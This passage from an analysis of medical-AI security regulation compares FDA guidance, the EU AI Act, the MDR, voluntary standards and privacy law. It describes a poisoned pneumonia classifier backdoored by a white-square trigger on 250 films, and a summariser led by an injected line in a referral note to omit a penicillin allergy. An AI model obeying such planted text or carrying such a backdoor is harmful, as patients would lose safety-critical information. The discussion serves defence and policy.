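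The recommendation most relevant to these attacks is threat modelling, in which a manufacturer works out how someone could attack the device and what would stop them. The FDA suggests assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay traffic. A manufacturer that made this assumption would have anticipated Mirsky and colleagues' interception of CT scans. The threat model should also cover risks from suppliers and updates. Poisoned training data would be among these risks, but the recommendation doesn't name it, so a manufacturer could overlook it.

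The guidance also advises manufacturers to rate a security risk by how easily someone could exploit it, because no one can calculate the probability of a deliberate attack from past incidents. A manufacturer that followed this advice couldn't dismiss the risk of poisoning just because nobody has documented a poisoned clinical model.

### The January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices

In its cybersecurity section, a separate FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning and "model evasion", another name for adversarial inputs, among the threats to consider. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the 67-page document covers the whole life of a device. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it recommends what to include in an application and how to design, deploy and maintain the device.

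The draft suggests penetration tests and fuzz tests, which feed software malformed inputs to see whether it fails. Fuzz tests are good at finding crashes but much less likely to find adversarial inputs, because random changes to a film barely affect a classifier's score. A manufacturer that wants to know how its classifier responds to an attack has to run one, such as PGD.

The guidance still appears to be a draft. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) described it as one in May 2026. The FDA has put the final version on its "B-list" of guidance it intends to publish if resources permit. The final version wouldn't be binding, but it would matter in practice because FDA reviewers can ask a company for more information before they authorise a device.

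### Clinical software that escapes device review

In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. They include billing and scheduling software, most electronic record systems and some software that supports clinical decisions. Decision support is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or ECGs.
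2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
3. It gives its recommendations to a healthcare professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The pneumonia classifier fails the first condition, so a company that wants to sell it needs to go through the FDA. The summariser probably doesn't need review if it only condenses notes for a clinician. If it also recommends treatment, it has to meet the fourth condition, which prompt injection can undermine. Even if a summary links every statement to its source, the links won't reveal a penicillin allergy that an injected line made the model leave out.

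Billing software is exempt too, although Finlayson considered the manipulation of billing codes the most realistic of the attacks he discussed.

Section 524B also applies only to those who submit a device for authorisation. Hospitals often use models built for their own patients without submitting them, and it is unsettled how far the FDA can regulate such models. The example hospital trains its own classifier, so it could start using both of its models without the FDA seeing a threat model.

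### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a pneumonia classifier sold in Europe would normally be high-risk.

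Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Its security duties include measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to four kinds of attack:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pretrained components
- adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality.

These duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. It must describe its security measures and test results in technical documentation, which the outside body can examine. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves a lot of room for argument. For example, a provider might say that a filter for poisoned films wasn't appropriate because its data came from trusted hospitals. The Article also doesn't specify how much protection is enough.

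Article 15 may not apply to a hospital that builds its own classifier. The MDR lets hospitals make devices for their own use without an outside assessment if they meet certain conditions, including showing that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. Since the high-risk category for devices depends on that assessment, a classifier made this way appears not to be high-risk. But a hospital that buys a high-risk classifier and substantially modifies it can take on the provider's duties.

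### Delay until August 2028

Article 15 of the AI Act was due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the date to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Even then, many products will be exempt for a while. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of a classifier in July 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early and may discourage them from redesigning an old classifier to resist attacks, since the redesign could trigger all the new duties.

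In the meantime, the MDR applies, and since 2021 it has required manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of information security, and to verify and validate it. It doesn't mention adversarial inputs or poisoning. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes a dual framework in which manufacturers of AI devices will have to comply with both laws. Another law firm, Steptoe, says they can still use the assessment procedures in device law.

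The amendments also allow the European Commission to switch off parts of the AI Act, including Article 15, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 which duties to limit. There is a good case for keeping Article 15 fully in force. According to the amending regulation, the high-risk requirements address risks specific to AI, including attacks by third parties, and complement product law without duplicating it. It would be difficult to argue that the MDR's general duty of information security already covers poisoned training data.

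### The proposal to move devices out of Article 15

A revision of the MDR that the Commission proposed in December 2025 may bring a larger change. It would move medical devices to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, where almost none of the high-risk duties apply directly. Devices would instead follow whatever AI requirements the EU wrote into device law.

The European Parliament wanted to integrate AI requirements into product laws during this year's amendments, but the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both sets of rules. MedTech Europe, an industry association, now calls the MDR revision the "critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns. The Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December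 (Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026)).

When Parliament committees considered the same move in the spring, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that AI devices would keep the high-risk label but "no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations". That fairly describes what Section B does by itself, but the long-term effect depends on what replaces Article 15. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* says the Commission would be responsible for updating the safety requirements in device law to take account of the AI Act.

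This year's amendments made the same change for industrial machinery, but they require the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028, so there should be no gap. A similar deadline for medical devices would answer much of the objection. Without one, a vendor could go for years with no specific duty to consider poisoning.

### Voluntary standards

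Organisations that want more specific advice can use several voluntary documents, which vary widely in how much they cover attacks on models.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, describes adversarial inputs, poisoning and prompt injection in the most detail, and also discusses defences and their weaknesses. But it is a reference work, so vendors can't be certified against it, and it doesn't set a minimum accuracy for classifiers under attack.

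NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is closer to a checklist. It applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST is also developing control overlays, which adapt its standard catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, such as fine-tuning a predictive model or running a language model assistant. Federal agencies have to use that catalogue, so the overlays could eventually matter a good deal to hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, but private hospitals would not have to follow them.

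ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for managing AI across an organisation, and outside auditors can certify compliance with it. Dhiman notes that it adds impact assessments, data governance and monitoring after deployment to the technical safeguards. Good records of where training data came from would help a hospital trace poisoned films. Certification shows that a vendor has a process for managing AI risks, but it is little evidence of how a particular classifier would behave under attack.

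HITRUST and the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry group, offer more specific controls. In late 2024, HITRUST introduced an AI security assessment that adds as many as 44 requirements to its existing certification, and outside assessors check whether they are met. The CSA's AI Controls Matrix, from July 2025, has 243 control objectives and lists data poisoning and model manipulation as threats. Vendors can assess themselves against the matrix, so a hospital should ask who did a vendor's assessment.

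In November 2025, the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the US government, previewed a series of AI security guides planned for release during 2026. Planned topics include secure design of AI devices, the risks of buying AI from other companies, and incidents such as model poisoning. The series is the only one of these efforts written mainly for hospitals and their suppliers.

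The table compares all of these documents with the main binding rules.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Encryption | Adversarial inputs | Poisoning | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Yes, US healthcare organisations and their vendors | Addressable | Not named | Not named | Periodic security evaluation; no test of the model |
| Section 524B | Yes, companies seeking authorisation for cyber devices, since March 2023 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Company must give reasonable assurance of security |
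| FDA guidance, February 2026 | No | Recommends cryptographic controls | Depends on the threat model | Depends on the threat model | Recommends security testing |
| FDA draft, January 2025 | No | Left to the general guidance | Named | Named | Suggests fuzz and penetration tests |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, providers of high-risk systems; from August 2028 for medical devices | Not named | Named | Named | Provider documents its tests; no set method |
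| MDR | Yes, device manufacturers, since May 2021 | Not named | Not named | Not named | General software validation |
| NIST AI 100-2 | No | Not its main subject | Named | Named | Describes attacks; no pass mark |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | No | Covered by the general framework | Covered | Covered | Sets goals; no set method |
| NIST control overlays | Not private hospitals | Covered by the general catalogue | In development | In development | In development |
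| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, but a contract can require it | Left to other standards | No specific defence | Data quality and provenance | Organisation chooses its tests |
| HITRUST AI assessment | No, but a contract can require it | Covered by the main certification | Covered | Covered | Outside assessor checks the controls |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | No, but a contract can require it | Covered | Covered | Covered | Self-assessment or outside audit |
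| Health Sector Coordinating Council | No | Not the focus | Planned | Planned | Planned |

### Is robustness testing rarely mandatory?

Abtahi and colleagues write that adversarial robustness testing is "rarely mandated in clinical validation or regulatory pathways". The table largely supports this claim, since none of the binding rules it lists requires a developer to run a particular attack on a clinical model and report how well the model withstood it.

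They go further and say that the AI Act and the MDR lack specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices. This is literally true but understates the effect of Article 15. A provider that must take measures against adversarial examples, and test its system against metrics set in advance, would have trouble showing that the measures work without attacking the model. Abtahi himself was more favourable in Karolinska Institutet's interview *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), saying that the Act has requirements "directly relevant to poisoning risk", though he doubted that regulation alone could prevent poisoning.

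The AI Act expressly requires adversarial testing only for the most powerful general-purpose models, whose developers have had to carry out and document such tests since August 2025. If the example hospital's summariser runs on one of these models, the model's developer should have tried to make it misbehave. But the tests are meant to find "systemic" risks, such as help with building weapons, so they may not show whether a line in an admission note can make the model omit an allergy.

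Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to require poisoning tests before a device goes on sale, monitoring for poisoning afterwards, and reports of suspected attacks. Reporting seems the easiest to introduce and would provide evidence that is now missing. A mandatory test for adversarial inputs is also feasible, because a regulator can specify the attack and its limits. A poisoning test is harder to write, because no acceptance test can rule out a backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know. A regulator could still require a vendor to screen its data or record where they came from.

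### Do privacy laws hide poisoning?

Abtahi and colleagues also argue that HIPAA and the GDPR make poisoning harder to detect, because finding poisoned records means comparing many patients, often across several hospitals. In their scenario of 200 to 500 paid fake patients, each visit looks genuine, and the attack is visible only in the pattern across visits. They describe a legal paradox in which a hospital needs evidence of an attack to justify the analysis that would produce that evidence.

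A US hospital checking its own records mostly avoids the paradox. HIPAA lets a hospital use patient data without asking each patient for "health care operations", which include quality assessment, patient safety work and auditing. Searching the film archive for repeated white squares, or the notes for repeated phrases, should easily qualify. The Security Rule also requires hospitals to review activity in their systems regularly.

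A hospital can treat a suspicious patient as usual and leave the visit out of the training set until someone has looked into it. It therefore doesn't need to turn the patient away, which Abtahi and colleagues also say is difficult because of discrimination law and the duty to provide emergency care.

Checks across hospitals are harder because HIPAA generally allows one hospital to send identifiable records to another for the second hospital's quality checks only if both have treated the patient. Hospitals can instead share counts or, under a written agreement, a "limited data set", which omits names and most other direct identifiers but can keep dates. If ten hospitals use the same vendor's classifier and each sees three unexplained missed pneumonias, none is likely to suspect an attack. Reporting all thirty misses together, with a description of the marks on the films, might prompt someone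 to look for a trigger.

The GDPR is stricter, but Abtahi and colleagues overstate its effect. They cite several of its articles, including Article 22, as requiring explicit consent for automated pattern analysis with legal or significant effects. Article 22 concerns decisions that software alone makes about a person. Flagging a film for a radiologist to review, or excluding it from training, isn't normally that kind of decision.

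A European hospital still needs a legal basis for the processing and an exception that covers health data. The GDPR recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, but public hospitals can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks. It also has an exception for ensuring the quality and safety of healthcare and medical devices, but this depends on a supporting EU or national law. The same check may therefore need legal advice in some countries and not in others.

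This year's amendments to the AI Act made one such check easier. The new Article 4a allows developers and users of AI to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This helps a hospital examine its own model. A classifier poisoned to miss pneumonia in one demographic group would look biased, so a search for bias could uncover the attack. But Article 4a does little for a joint investigation, because it forbids passing the data to other parties and requires that the data be deleted once the bias has been corrected.

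The paper's abstract says that privacy rules substantially delay detection. In the body, Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that both laws permit security processing and call the difficulties "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". This more modest claim is convincing. They report that most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because they worry about compliance, and such worries can lead a legal department to stop a check that the law allows. Nobody has measured the resulting delay, and the paper's figure of 12 to 24 months for the European Health Data Space is an estimate.

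Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the server, so the server can't inspect individual updates for poisoning, but neither HIPAA nor the GDPR specifically requires hospitals to use it. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt detailed rules for the European Health Data Space, and Abtahi and colleagues suggest using those rules to require defences against poisoned updates.

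### What a compliant system can still get wrong

Suppose a German hospital buys a pneumonia classifier in 2029, after Article 15 has taken effect. The vendor has encrypted its data, recorded where every film came from, filtered the training set for poison and tested the model with PGD. But a technician at one of the hospitals that supplied films put a white square on 250 of them, and the filter missed them because the archive was so large. The vendor may well have taken every "appropriate" measure, but the classifier still classifies pneumonia as normal whenever the square appears.

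A vendor could also report excellent PGD results for a model that fails when someone puts a conspicuous patch on the film.

The example hospital's summariser could meet every technical standard in the HIPAA Security Rule and still omit a patient's penicillin allergy. This could happen if an outside clinic sent a referral note with a hidden instruction to leave out allergies. Every security check would pass, as with the planted instruction that Amanna and Shinde describe. Dhiman's deployment patterns might not help, even if used carefully. He links only one of the five, the protected enclave, to HIPAA's integrity standard, and an enclave would deliver the instruction to the model unchanged.

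HIPAA's breach notification rule wouldn't apply either, because nobody saw patient data without permission. If the clinician notices the missing allergy and corrects it, the hospital may treat it as an ordinary AI mistake. Other hospitals that receive notes from the same clinic would then hear nothing about the attack.
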